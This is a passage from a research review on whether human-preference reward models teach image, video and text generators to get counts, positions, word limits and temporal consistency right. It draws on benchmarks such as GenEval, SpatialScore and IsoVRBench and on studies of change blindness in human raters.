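About 10,000 pairs on counting improved the model's counting far more than 120,000 preference pairs had. The model could evidently learn to count better, so neither its design nor its pretraining explains why preference training hadn't taught it to. The preference votes either contained too little information about number or mixed it with too much other information. The results for position were mixed. The new pairs more than reversed the drop in the WhatsUp score but slightly lowered the CV-Bench score,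 and the study doesn't explain why.

Both the new information and the pair format could have contributed to the improvement. To separate their effects, the researchers trained another copy on the same datasets in their original form, mostly questions and answers, alongside the usual preference pairs. That copy reached 67.7% on CV-Bench counting and 87.2% on CountBench, achieving roughly 60–70% of the gain from the shared-image pairs. On WhatsUp it achieved only 40% of the gain. For counting, then, the information seems to matter more than the format.

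Much of this information also came from people. SpatialSense, one of the sources for spatial relations, is a crowdsourced collection of statements about where things are in photographs. People can supply useful labels on position when asked about it.

The training pairs and most of the tests used captions, so the model might have improved only at comparing captions. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides a check with pairs of images for the same prompt, where human experts confirmed which image fits better. After training with shared-image pairs, Su's model ranked 75.0% of the counting pairs correctly, up from 66.1% with preference pairs only, and 75.0% of the spatial pairs, up from 67.1%. MJ-Bench has only 55 counting pairs and 75 spatial pairs, so these gains amount to about five and six pairs respectively. The overall gain, from 62.4% to 68.0% across more than 700 pairs, is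 stronger evidence that the model also improved at comparing images.

### Effects on generators

A reward model can improve a generator's output without retraining it, by picking the best of many images. Su and colleagues had SD-Turbo make 50 images per prompt. The images their reward model picked passed GenEval 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for HPSv3, the second-best reward model. With FLUX.1-Schnell, a stronger generator, their model's picks passed 78.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the next best model.

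The difference was much larger when the reward models trained a generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from about 46% on GenEval at step 10 to 39% at step 50 when trained with the version that had learned only from preference pairs. It reached 61.5% with the shared-image version. Images from both generators had the same average score on the aesthetic predictor, so the gain in accuracy did not measurably reduce aesthetic quality.

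Training reveals weaknesses that selection doesn't, probably because selection can only choose among images the generator already produces, while training makes pretty but wrong images more common if the reward model scores them highly.

### One prompt, two images

Tang and colleagues avoided captions by testing reward models on pairs of images. They had GPT-5 write a prompt with several spatial relations and then change one to three of them. One prompt put a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, and the altered version swapped them. They made both images with the same generator, which kept differences in style small. The reward model had to give the image from the original prompt the higher score.

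Human reviewers discarded a pair if the first image did not match the original prompt or if both images showed the same layout. The final test has 365 pairs.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training | 60.2% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without further training | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
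| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 95.8% |

With 365 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 45% and 55%, so the three older reward models are again at chance. HPSv3 beats the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B here, but did worse than it on most of the caption tests. That fits the suspicion that captions exaggerate the damage from preference training. However, the lead is only five points, and the tasks differed, since HPSv3 scored each image separately while Qwen saw both and chose one. Neither study tested HPSv3's successor, HPSv3++.

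Tang's group built their own reward model, SpatialScore, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that scored 60.2%. They trained it on 80,000 pairs made in the same way as the test. A smaller version with three billion parameters still reached 89.1%, well above the 72-billion-parameter model without this training, so the training pairs mattered more than model size. SpatialScore's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on these pairs, is only two or three pairs and could easily be chance.

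### Construction or careful checking?

The success of SpatialScore suggests that careful human checking can supply the information about position that quick preferences lack. The reviewers answered a specific question about each pair, and beauty was irrelevant to it. They probably missed few bad pairs, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers matched 95% of the labels in the test.

But the label for the correct image came from how the pair was made, not from the reviewers. Once GPT-5 has swapped the pan and the kettle, the image that should match the original prompt is known before anyone looks. Making pairs this way also removed most of the difference in style that lets a reward model score images by their looks. The reviewers removed the cases where a generator had not followed its prompt, and the team chose generators that seldom make this mistake.

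The way the pairs were constructed therefore probably explains most of the result. Suppose that, without review, neither image had been the better match in a fifth of the pairs. The labels on those pairs would be random, so about one label in ten would be wrong. Random errors at that rate usually do a reward model little harm. Review would matter more if the generators' failures followed a pattern, and it matters a great deal for the test, where bad labels would limit every model's score.

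No experiment in the study separates the two contributions. Training a second copy of the model on unreviewed pairs could do so. Researchers could also test what people can see by hiding the origin of each image and having raters choose the correct image, first at a glance and then with time to check every relation.

Tang and colleagues then trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore as its reward. Its average SpatialScore rose from 2.18 to 7.81, but it was trained to increase that score, so tests with other judges are more convincing. On long prompts in UniGenBench++, which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.1% for two-dimensional layouts and from 74.2% to 80.1% for three-dimensional ones. A copy trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval's checked reward got much worse on the same prompts.

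On GenEval, the generator trained with SpatialScore improved from 19% to 37% on position, so it still failed most of those prompts. Its accuracy on counting rose from 70% to 88%, even though the reward model's training pairs were designed to differ in position, not number, possibly because a prompt describing where each of several objects goes also requires the generator to draw all of them.

In *SpatialReward*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report that general reward models often accept plausible images with objects in the wrong places. Their reward relies less on human judgment. Object detectors locate the items in the image, and a vision-language model uses those locations to check the relations in the prompt. Generators trained with this reward placed objects more accurately.

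## Do image generators trained on human feedback get counts and positions right?

Human feedback can improve a generator's counts and positions when a prompt asks for only a few objects, but checked rewards often improve them more. The open generators that researchers have tested rarely produce the exact number when a prompt asks for more than about ten objects. Many of the errors exist before any feedback training, so raters can't be the only cause.

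### Yes-or-no labels on simple prompts

In an early experiment, raters judged only whether images matched their prompts, and their labels helped. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make about 27,500 images. The prompts specified a number from one to five, a colour, a background or a combination of these, such as two blue dogs in the forest. Raters saw three images for the same prompt and marked each one "good" or "bad".

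The original generator was much worse at counting than at colour. Raters marked 34% of its counting images as good, compared with 70% of its colour images. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels, then trained the generator further, giving more weight to images with higher scores. In a comparison on 120 prompts, with nine raters for each, the new generator matched the text up to 47% better, but its image quality was slightly lower. A simpler version trained only on the labelled images lost much more quality.

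The 47% covers every kind of prompt, so it doesn't measure how much the counts alone improved. Some of the reward model's training also used prompts altered by a program. For each image that raters had marked good, the program generated altered prompts, such as "blue dog" for a picture of a red dog, and the model had to pick out the original. Su's group later used a similar idea in its shared-image pairs. The experiment also barely tested the raters' eyesight, because people can recognize nearly all of the numbers it used without counting.

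### What GenEval tests

Later studies mostly measure progress with GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark that needs no human raters. Its 553 prompts cover six tasks: drawing one object, two different objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours. An object detector, Mask2Former, finds the objects in each image. A program then counts them or compares the positions of their centres, and a second model identifies colours. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

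Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval against people by having annotators describe 1,200 images, including how many of each object they saw and where. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. When all five annotators agreed on an image, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. Its detector has the most trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind and with simple drawings such as clip art.

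GenEval's counting prompts specify only two, three or four objects, and its position prompts contain a single relation between two objects. People judge both well at a glance, so a high score can't show that a generator handles the properties raters tend to miss. A low score is more informative because raters' eyesight probably doesn't explain it.

### Training on GenEval's own detector

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the GenEval detector to compute rewards. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated a group of images, the detector scored them, and training made the images that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward for counting prompts was the partial-credit formula given earlier. For position prompts, part of the reward was for including the right objects and the rest was for placing them correctly.

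| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, two to four objects | 50% | 95% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Position, with kinds of objects absent from training | 26% | 84% |
| Counting five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |

The first two rows may overstate the generator's ability, because training and testing used the same detector. On T2I-CompBench++, a test with different objects and relations, the gains were smaller. The score for number rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and the score for two-dimensional position from 0.29 to 0.54. The last row shows that some of what the generator learned about number generalized beyond the training examples, although it still failed about half of the prompts for five or six objects.

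The generator reached 95% on GenEval overall with or without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it.

*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an overall GenEval score of 96% with a later method, so the benchmark now has little room to separate the best methods.

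### One generator, several rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained a copy of the generator on PickScore, but they don't report its GenEval score. Zhou and colleagues provide the missing comparison by training copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on the same 100,000 prompts and with the same settings, changing only the reward.

| Reward | Counting, two to four objects | Position |
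|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model | 48% | 24% |
| PickScore | 77% | 31% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 70% |
| UnifiedReward | 90% | 81% |
| SpatialReward, based on detectors | 86% | 98% |

The untrained generator scores 59% on counting here and 50% in the Flow-GRPO paper, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences still show that training with preference models can improve counting of small groups. PickScore raised the counting score by 18 points, and UnifiedReward, which Li and colleagues class as a preference model, did slightly better than the detector-based reward. You'd expect this if raters notice errors in groups of two to four.

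The position results are harder to explain. Training with ImageReward raised the generator's position score by 42 points, although ImageReward's own position judgments were no better than chance in tests by Su's and Tang's groups. Perhaps the generator became better at drawing both objects, since an image with one missing can't pass the position test. But training with PickScore improved that skill just as much and barely changed the position score. Zhou's table has only one result for each reward, and a second training run might give different results.

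The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL judged position well in Su's tests, but using it as a reward unexpectedly made the generator slightly worse. Evidently, a reward model needs more than the ability to judge position, because the training score also has to reflect that ability.

CLIP lacks the ability to judge position, and training a generator on its score didn't teach that ability. In *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on CLIP's score. With two standard methods, counting stayed at 71% and position fell from 24% to 21–22%. With their own method, counting rose to 75% and position fell to 21%. CLIP did not learn from human votes, so raters did not cause this failure. Luo and colleagues also trained copies on HPSv3, but their main results for those copies cover only preference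 scores.

### Steering a finished generator

A reward can also improve one image at a time, without changing the generator. Image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. ReNO adjusts the noise until several reward models (ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP) score the picture higher. *D2D* (Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu, 2025) used an object detector instead and compared the results on SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator.

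| Steering | Exact count, 2–10 objects | Exact count, 11–20 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 3% |
| ReNO (preference models and CLIP) | 42% | 5% |
| Detector | 56% | 10% |

Preference models helped here too, and most of the detector's lead over them seems to come from a new way of searching for better noise, which Yoo and her co-authors also introduced. When they used the detector's signal with ReNO's older search, 43% of images had exact counts, barely more than ReNO achieved with preference models. On a second set of prompts, for one to ten objects, the figures were 32% with the detector and 28% with preference models.

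With the detector as the reward, nine in ten images still had the wrong count for prompts with 11 to 20 objects. The detector counts more reliably than a hurried rater, but training with it did not overcome the generator's difficulty with large groups.

### Learning from coloured shapes

Detectors and preference models both make mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much a perfectly accurate reward would help. Li and colleagues came close to such a reward with their pixel functions for coloured shapes. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 100,000 fairly simple scenes of these shapes, then tested it on ordinary prompts.

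The skills transferred to real objects, although the generator had seen no prompts about them during this training. On GenEval, its counting score rose by about 10 percentage points, its position score by 15, and its overall score from 62% to 73%. A copy trained on prompts about real objects, with a vision-language model as judge, reached 69% overall. On ordinary prompts, people preferred the shape-trained generator's images to the original's in 72% of comparisons.

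After training on shapes, two automatic measures of appearance fell slightly, and in one example a vase came out flat and unshaded, like the training shapes. On GenEval2, a newer test, the score rose only from 0.24 to 0.27. GenEval stops at four objects, so we can't tell from its counting gain whether a generator trained on shapes learns to draw twelve apples.

### Past ten objects

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested larger numbers. They prompted five open generators for images of 2 to 30 objects and had people count the objects in 3,088 of the images without knowing what had been requested.

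Scoring only exact counts can mislead at these numbers, because a generator that draws 21 objects when the prompt specifies 25 is marked wrong, just like one that draws six for every prompt. To distinguish the two, Yue and Vance started two images from the same noise, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked how often the larger number produced more objects, leaving out ties. A generator that ignores the number would score about 50%.

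| Generator | Exact count, 12–30 objects | Larger request gives more objects, 12–25 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 47% |
| SDXL | 3% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4% | 57% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 13% | 73% |
| Qwen-Image | 21% | 78% |

When asked for two to eight objects, all five generators scored at least 80% on the second measure. Above ten, the number requested had little effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose typical image contained between four and nine objects. The figures come from only 16 kinds of object, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. Qwen-Image passes 90% of GenEval's counting prompts in Zhou's table of results, but success on GenEval doesn't predict success on this test.

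FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image followed large numbers about as well as a simulated estimator whose typical error is 30% to 45% of the number. The errors in people's estimates also grow with the number, but this similarity doesn't show that the generators learned the pattern from raters, because many noisy processes have errors of this kind. The weaker generators also make mistakes large enough for people to see at a glance. With a Weber fraction between 0.15 and 0.31, the range in the dot experiments, a person who glances at pictures of 12 and 25 objects can tell which has more at least 93% of the time. The limits of quick estimation are therefore a poor explanation for a generator's failure to draw more desks for "twenty-five" than for "twelve".

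Object detectors, like human raters, miss many objects in crowded scenes, and these misses can reverse a result. Grounding DINO detected fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s images when the prompt specified 25 than when it specified 12, while people counted more in the images for 25. A generator trained on that detector's counts would learn from a consistent undercount, much as it would from raters who undercount.

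People who clicked on each object did better, but their first two counts matched exactly on just 50–82% of the pictures. When separate studies settled on a final count for the same picture, the two counts typically differed by about 12%. Careful people were the best reference Yue and Vance had for crowds of 12 to 30, although people are usually seen as the less reliable part of the process.

Even careful raters count less reliably as the number of objects grows. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) had three people count the objects in each of 14,400 images. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects and 0.33 for requests of 76 to 100. With that many objects, neither a rater nor a detector can give a reliable exact count.

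### What the newest generators can do

NumBench also scored five commercial systems, but its results are a poor guide to how such systems perform in late 2026. The team collected the images between January 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI's came from DALL-E 3, an old model. The score also gives substantial credit for near misses, since it falls in proportion to the relative error. The best system scored below 0.75 on requests for up to 25 objects. Yue and Vance calculate that a generator that always drew sixteen objects would have an average relative error of 0.27 on their requests for more than ten objects, which would give it about 0.73 on such a scale.

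Li and colleagues' coloured-shape test covers newer systems, and its 10,000 main tasks combine numbers, positions, sizes and colours. GPT-Image-2 solved 87% of these tasks, ranging from 98% of the simplest fifth to 66% of the most complex. The best open generator, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19%. On a harder set, the newer GPT-Image-2.5 solved 21%, GPT-Image-2 solved 10%, and the best Gemini model solved 7%.

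Generators can score this low while getting most details right, because an image passes only if it meets every requirement. A scene with twenty independent requirements, each met 93% of the time, would pass only 23% of the time. Averaged over the commercial models, images met 95% of the requirements about an object's colour and shape, but only 31% of those that asked for two groups to have the same number of objects and 33% of those that asked for several times as many of one object as of another.

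Image generators also get counts and positions wrong with ordinary objects. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) wrote prompts for *Imag-Eval* that combined counts and positions with sizes, colours, facial expressions and written signs. Human annotators checked the images, and Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 70% on counting and 73% on spatial relations, although no prompt asked for more than five objects. The annotators could see which model had made each image, and the researchers generated only one image per prompt, so the exact figures are less certain than the general finding that counting and positioning are difficult.

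People can easily check groups of up to five objects, so raters' eyesight doesn't explain this failure well either. Raters may still lose patience with prompts that have many requirements, since checking several relations takes time.

Scores like these also can't show which part of a commercial generator's training produced its successes, because companies can mix several kinds of feedback. If a company combined votes with a checklist like the one Ban and colleagues used, the generator could learn to count from the checklist even if the votes contributed nothing.

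### Errors that begin before feedback

Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from large collections of images and captions, without feedback training. It passed 35% of GenEval's counting prompts and only 4% of its position prompts, according to results compiled by Liu and colleagues. Feedback training therefore did not create this weakness, though it may fail to repair it. Raters could see such errors at a glance, and Lee's raters did notice them.

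Some of the weakness may lie in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers the image-making part of the generator can use. Older generators rely on CLIP, which Yue and Vance note counts poorly. The two generators in their study that best followed prompts for large numbers of objects use language models as encoders. But the generators also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect.

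In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the main fault seems to occur after the prompt is encoded. Yue and Vance could recover the order of large numbers from the encoded prompt, so the information reaches the part of the model that makes the image. It affects the first steps of drawing, when the layout takes shape, but not in a consistent direction. Changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" changes the count about as much as starting from fresh noise does, and the new count is as likely to be lower as higher. Amplifying the number's signal didn't help much, and neither did further training on images of crowds with known counts.

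Supplying the layout worked much better. When the researchers hid a faint grid with the right number of objects in the starting noise, the generator drew the requested number in 59% of images, compared with 4% when it had only the prompt. It can therefore draw a large group of separate objects, but it lacks a reliable way to turn a number word into a layout with that many places.

That result also limits what better raters could achieve. The generator was trained further on accurately counted images and still did not learn to follow large numbers. Training on a reward might still work, because it compares many of the generator's own images. But if the generator almost never draws 20 objects on request, there would be few successes to reinforce. Flow-GRPO's formula eases this problem by giving partial credit, so 15 objects earn more than 10 when the prompt asks for 20.

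Captions are a plausible cause of the missing link between large numbers and pictures. People are more likely to write "a bowl of apples" than "seventeen apples". If number words in captions follow the 1/n² pattern that Cheyette and Piantadosi describe for numbers in general, "twenty" appears about one four-hundredth as often as "one". A generator would then be trained on few pictures captioned with large numbers. Some of those captions may also be wrong, since a writer who says there are twenty birds in a tree has probably estimated.

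Crowding makes large groups harder still. Wadhwa and colleagues model an image as M separate places where an object can appear. If a generator puts n objects into places at random, two that land in the same place merge into one. When n is small compared with M, the expected number of lost objects is about

n(n − 1) / 2M

With 100 places, merging removes an average of about 0.2 apples from a request for seven and about 1.9 from a request for twenty, so the loss grows ninefold while the number requested less than triples. In tests, prompts for a grid scored 0.45 on average, and prompts for a random arrangement scored 0.32. This difference fits the model but doesn't prove it, and merging can't explain why generators sometimes draw too many objects.

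These causes make it hard to measure how much of the error on larger numbers comes from the raters. A direct test would train one copy of a generator on quick votes about images of five to twenty objects, and another on careful human counts of the same images. The generator would be the more likely cause if both copies miscounted, and the quick votes would be if only the copy trained on them did. Comparisons so far have changed the reward model and the labels at the same time, and often the training method too.

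### Word limits in text

Text poses a similar problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a summary of at most 200 words and gets two answers, one with 190 words and one with 230. They look about the same length on the screen, and few raters would count the words, though a program can do it instantly.

Training on human votes may even make models less accurate. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues studied language models trained on preference data and found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement in reward. Length affects reward in these models as beauty does in image generators.

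Developers of language models have therefore turned to checked rewards for such instructions. Li and colleagues cite work that rewards a model when a program confirms, for example, that an answer uses a certain word at least three times. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to length. They added word limits to prompts and built preference pairs in which an answer over the limit lost to one within it. Models trained on these pairs exceeded the limits much less often than models trained on ordinary pairs.

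As with images, some of the difficulty lies in the model. Language models write in tokens, which are often parts of words, and they have to plan an ending before they reach the length limit. But the improvement from Yuan's pairs shows that ordinary preference pairs had left out something the models could learn. Raters with a word counter could have supplied the same information.

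## Does the same hold for consistency over long videos and texts?

People often miss changes to an object while a cut or an obstacle hides it, so raters' votes probably contain little information about such errors. However, video reward models also fail on errors that raters see immediately, and no study seems to isolate change blindness in people who rate generated videos. Readers of long texts also miss many errors, but because of limited memory and knowledge rather than limited sight.

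Suppose a generated video shows a cook taking an apple from a bowl of seven. The video cuts to her face and then back to the bowl, which now holds eight. Each shot of the bowl looks fine on its own. To catch the error, a rater has to remember the first shot and compare it with the second.

### Why people miss changes

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change when a cut, blink or other interruption hides the moment it happens. Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, explain that a change normally produces a brief local signal, such as a flicker, which draws attention to it. An interruption produces stronger signals elsewhere, so the local signal no longer draws attention to the change.

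In the flicker method, a picture alternates with an altered copy, with a blank screen between them, until the viewer finds the difference. In *The hazards of perception*, Gunnell, Kunar and colleagues (2019) used this method in a course for drivers, showing each picture for 750 ms and each blank for 250 ms. They report that people are exceptionally bad at the task, even when they can look for a long time.

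Howe and Webb showed each picture only once. Ten people saw two photographs of the same woman for 1.5 seconds each, with a one-second blank between them. On average, they reported 73 out of 100 changes but correctly identified only 60, although they knew each change would be to one of nine features, such as her hat, glasses or lipstick.

Cuts in films have a similar effect. In 1997, Daniel Levin and Daniel Simons showed ten people a short film of a conversation in which nine details changed across cuts. Only one reported noticing any of the changes. When the viewers watched again, knowing to look for changes, they caught about two of the nine on average.

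In the best-known experiment, as Gunnell and colleagues describe it, an experimenter started a conversation with a pedestrian in the street, workmen carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else.

How much people miss depends on what changes and how long they look. In *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing* (Attwood, Kennard and colleagues, 2018), 31 people watched a camera pan from one museum object to another that was nearly identical, and saw each for one second. They missed the difference in 47% of cases, but the rate ranged from 6% to 93% across the twelve pairs. Large, high-contrast differences were easiest to see. More time also helped, much as it does with counting. In pilot tests with photographs, people missed the differences in 57% of pairs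 when they saw each object for a quarter of a second, and in 15% when they had five seconds.

Change blindness differs from inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice a whole object because they are paying attention to something else. In the standard example, many viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game. A rater who watches the cook's face and overlooks her third hand makes the same kind of error, because they could see that the hand is wrong without remembering an earlier shot.

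### Nothing stored, or stored but not compared?

Researchers have two main explanations for change blindness. One is that people store only what they attend to, so they have nothing to compare with the new view. The other is that they store the old view but don't compare it with the new one.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who miss a change remember what they saw. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn* (Levin, Seiffert and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which one person secretly took another's place during a conversation. Participants who missed the switch were often no better than chance at picking either person out of a line-up. But in an experiment with short videos, viewers who missed a change recognised the original object or actor as accurately as viewers who noticed it.

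Levin and colleagues' own experiment falls between these results. They showed 80 students instructional videos lasting four to six minutes and warned them that something would change. A tone and a 100 ms blank accompanied each change, but the students caught only 57% of the changes. After missing a change, they picked the correct version of the object from two options 75% of the time, compared with 92% after noticing one. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't remember the object, they remembered it in about half of the cases they missed.

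Looking at the right place didn't guarantee that the students would notice a change either. They had looked at both the old and new versions for at least a sixth of a second in 60% of the changes they missed and 56% of the changes they noticed.

Which explanation is right affects what a rater needs to do to catch the change. A question about the apples may be enough to prompt the comparison if the rater has stored the first bowl in memory; otherwise the rater has to watch again. But raters may not realize that they need a prompt or a second viewing, because people overestimate how many changes they would notice. Gunnell and colleagues cite a study in which people confidently predicted that they would see certain changes, although few of those tested did.

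### Which video errors should raters miss?

These experiments suggest that raters will miss many changes across a cut, such as a cup that changes colour or an apple that reappears. They will probably also miss changes behind an obstacle. Generators do make such errors. *GeCo* (2025), a method for measuring geometric consistency, includes a test set of clips in which something blocks part of the scene and a different object appears there afterwards. An automatic measure based on motion failed almost completely on these clips because it couldn't match what was visible before and after. A measure based on scene depth worked much better.

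Raters probably also miss slow changes. Gunnell and colleagues note that people can miss a gradual change even without an interruption, probably because it never produces a sudden signal. If the cook's green apron fades to brown over ten seconds, a rater may see nothing wrong.

Raters should be much better at catching a visible flicker or jump, because the error itself attracts attention. They should also find it easier to see changes that don't fit the scene. An apple that turns into a shoe is more noticeable than one that turns into a pear.

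A change that most raters miss can still shift the overall vote slightly. If one rater in ten notices it and the rest choose at random, the earlier calculation implies that about 400 votes would be enough to detect it.

### How people rate videos

Many rating forms have no separate score for this kind of error. *Reward Lightning* (2026) had five professional annotators score videos for motion, match to the prompt and visual quality, then turned the scores into 64,390 preference pairs. None of the three scores was specifically for consistency. VideoReward, a widely used video reward model, has a similar set of scores, according to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026). *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) combines consistency, smoothness, flicker and stutter under "temporal quality". Raters could therefore give a low score because of obvious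 flicker alone, or a high one without checking whether objects stayed consistent.

Studies also differ in their viewing rules. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), raters had to watch each video at least once before scoring it. Raters in *Edited Endpoints as Selective Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026) could replay two videos but could not pause them or drag back to a particular moment. A rater who cannot pause sees the cook's bowl only for as long as the shot lasts, and may not have time to count the apples.

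Some researchers have found that people struggle to judge changes over time. The raters for *TempoControl* (2025) were graduate students in computer vision and related fields, and several had trouble telling which video showed an object at the right moment when the timing differed by only one or two seconds. For *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025), a test of long videos, people rated the consistency of characters and backgrounds but not more abstract kinds of consistency, which the researchers thought people would judge less reliably.

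Agreement between raters is often fairly high, but seems to be lower for properties that require careful comparison:

- In *VEFX-Bench* (2026), which tests video editing, two raters gave the same score for rendering quality 87.2% of the time. They agreed 72.2% of the time on whether an edit had changed anything it shouldn't have, a judgment that depends on comparing the edited video with the original.
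- In a pilot study for *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), six students agreed less about whether videos obeyed physics than about objects or actions.
- When Lin and colleagues' raters had a preference between two videos for the same prompt, two of them agreed 74.5% of the time on physics and 76.0% on general scores, which included whether objects persisted.

These figures can't measure the number of errors that every rater missed. The choice of pairs can also raise agreement. The annotators for *UVE* (2025) labelled only pairs they felt confident about, and the researchers discarded the rest. Agreement was high (kappa 0.80), but this rule probably removed many pairs whose differences were hard to see.

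### Where viewers look

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence about what viewers miss. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people five-second clips, half real and half from Google's generator Veo 3.1. In one generated clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly changes from green to brown. People who thought the clip was real had looked less at the tennis ball than people who recognized the clip as generated. In another clip, a balloon bursts while one stick turns into two. People who were simply watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those checking whether the clip was real looked more at the sticks.

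Both examples are single clips, and neither change is hidden by a cut. They still suggest that a rater asked only to pick a favorite may watch the main event and miss the error beside it.

A second viewing seems to help. For *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people watched each clip twice before judging it. On the second viewing, they looked less at the areas that a model predicted would catch the eye. In a clip of a juice dispenser, viewers first watched the stream of juice and later looked more at the level in the dispenser, which did not drop as the juice poured out.

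Judgments after two viewings were right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% after one viewing of similar clips in the earlier study. The people and some of the clips were different, so the second viewing may not explain the whole difference. Participants in both studies also knew that some videos were generated and were looking for signs of it, which makes them more alert than ordinary raters.

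A direct test of change blindness would show raters two versions of the same error, one where the change happens on screen and one where it happens across a cut. If raters penalized only the first, change blindness would be the likely reason. Researchers could then train a reward model on each set of votes to see whether the models also fail to penalize the error hidden by the cut.

### Reward models miss what people see

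In *IsoVRBench*, the best recent test of video reward models, Li, He and colleagues (2026) separated properties that ordinary preference pairs mix together. They made worse versions of generated videos that differed in a chosen way, for example by cutting a clip into six segments and putting them in the wrong order. They then checked whether nine reward models scored the original higher. Human raters judged 45 pairs of each type.

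| What was worse in the altered video | Human raters | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the segments | 100% | 60.8% |
| Smoothness, because frames were held | 93% | 71.6% |
| Motion between fixed frames | 100% | 84.7% |
| Match to one detail of the prompt | 98% | 78.9% |
| Visual quality, from fewer generation steps | 84% | 80.5% |
| Overall quality, from a smaller generator | 98% | 89.6% |

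The reward models and the raters had different weaknesses. People had the most trouble judging visual quality, and the best reward model scored within four points of them there. On the order of events, people made no mistakes and the best reward model trailed them by 39 points. With only 45 pairs, people's true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%, still far below the models' error rate.

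Human perception is therefore a poor explanation for this failure. Preference votes may contain little information about the order of events because ordinary generators rarely produce shuffled videos. A reward model can also score well in an easier way, by recognizing the better generator, much as an image reward model can by recognizing beauty. In several video benchmarks, knowing which two generators made the videos was enough to predict 74–78% of the human preferences.

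General vision-language models, which were not trained as video reward models, had the same difficulty. GPT-4.1 got 58.9% of the reordered pairs right. Showing the models more frames made little difference on average, although VideoReward improved to 66.1% at its best setting.

Training on suitable pairs made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on 160,000 automatically made pairs, and the models scored 84.9% and 89.5% on reordered clips from new prompts. One of them was trained without any human preference labels. In a three-way comparison, raters chose videos from the generator trained with that model 55.4% of the time it appeared, compared with 43.3% for the generator trained with VideoReward. As with counting and position in images, the models could learn a property that they had not learned from earlier preference data.

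This test shows that reward models can miss visible errors, but not whether raters would catch hidden ones. Putting segments in the wrong order creates sudden jumps, which people should notice, and none of the eight alterations changes an object across a cut or behind an obstacle.

### A reward for consistency can reward stillness

Automatic measures of consistency can favor videos with less motion, because a frozen video is perfectly consistent. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) compared edited videos with three altered versions that had less motion: two that repeated frames and one that showed only the first frame. Two such measures scored one of the altered versions highest every time.

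The learned reward models VideoScore-v1.1 and VideoReward chose a video with reduced motion in 80% and 76% of cases, which the study describes as the same bias. But three of the four candidates had reduced motion, so a model choosing at random would pick one of them 75% of the time. These two results look more like an inability to judge motion than a clear preference for less of it.

Scoring frames separately also prevents a reward model from detecting changes between frames, regardless of its training labels. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) trained a video generator with a reward based on how well a detector could find people in each frame. The reward was high even for a video in which a person's appearance changed during fast movement, because every frame looked correct by itself. All the other reward models in the comparison also failed on this case.

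### Generators across cuts

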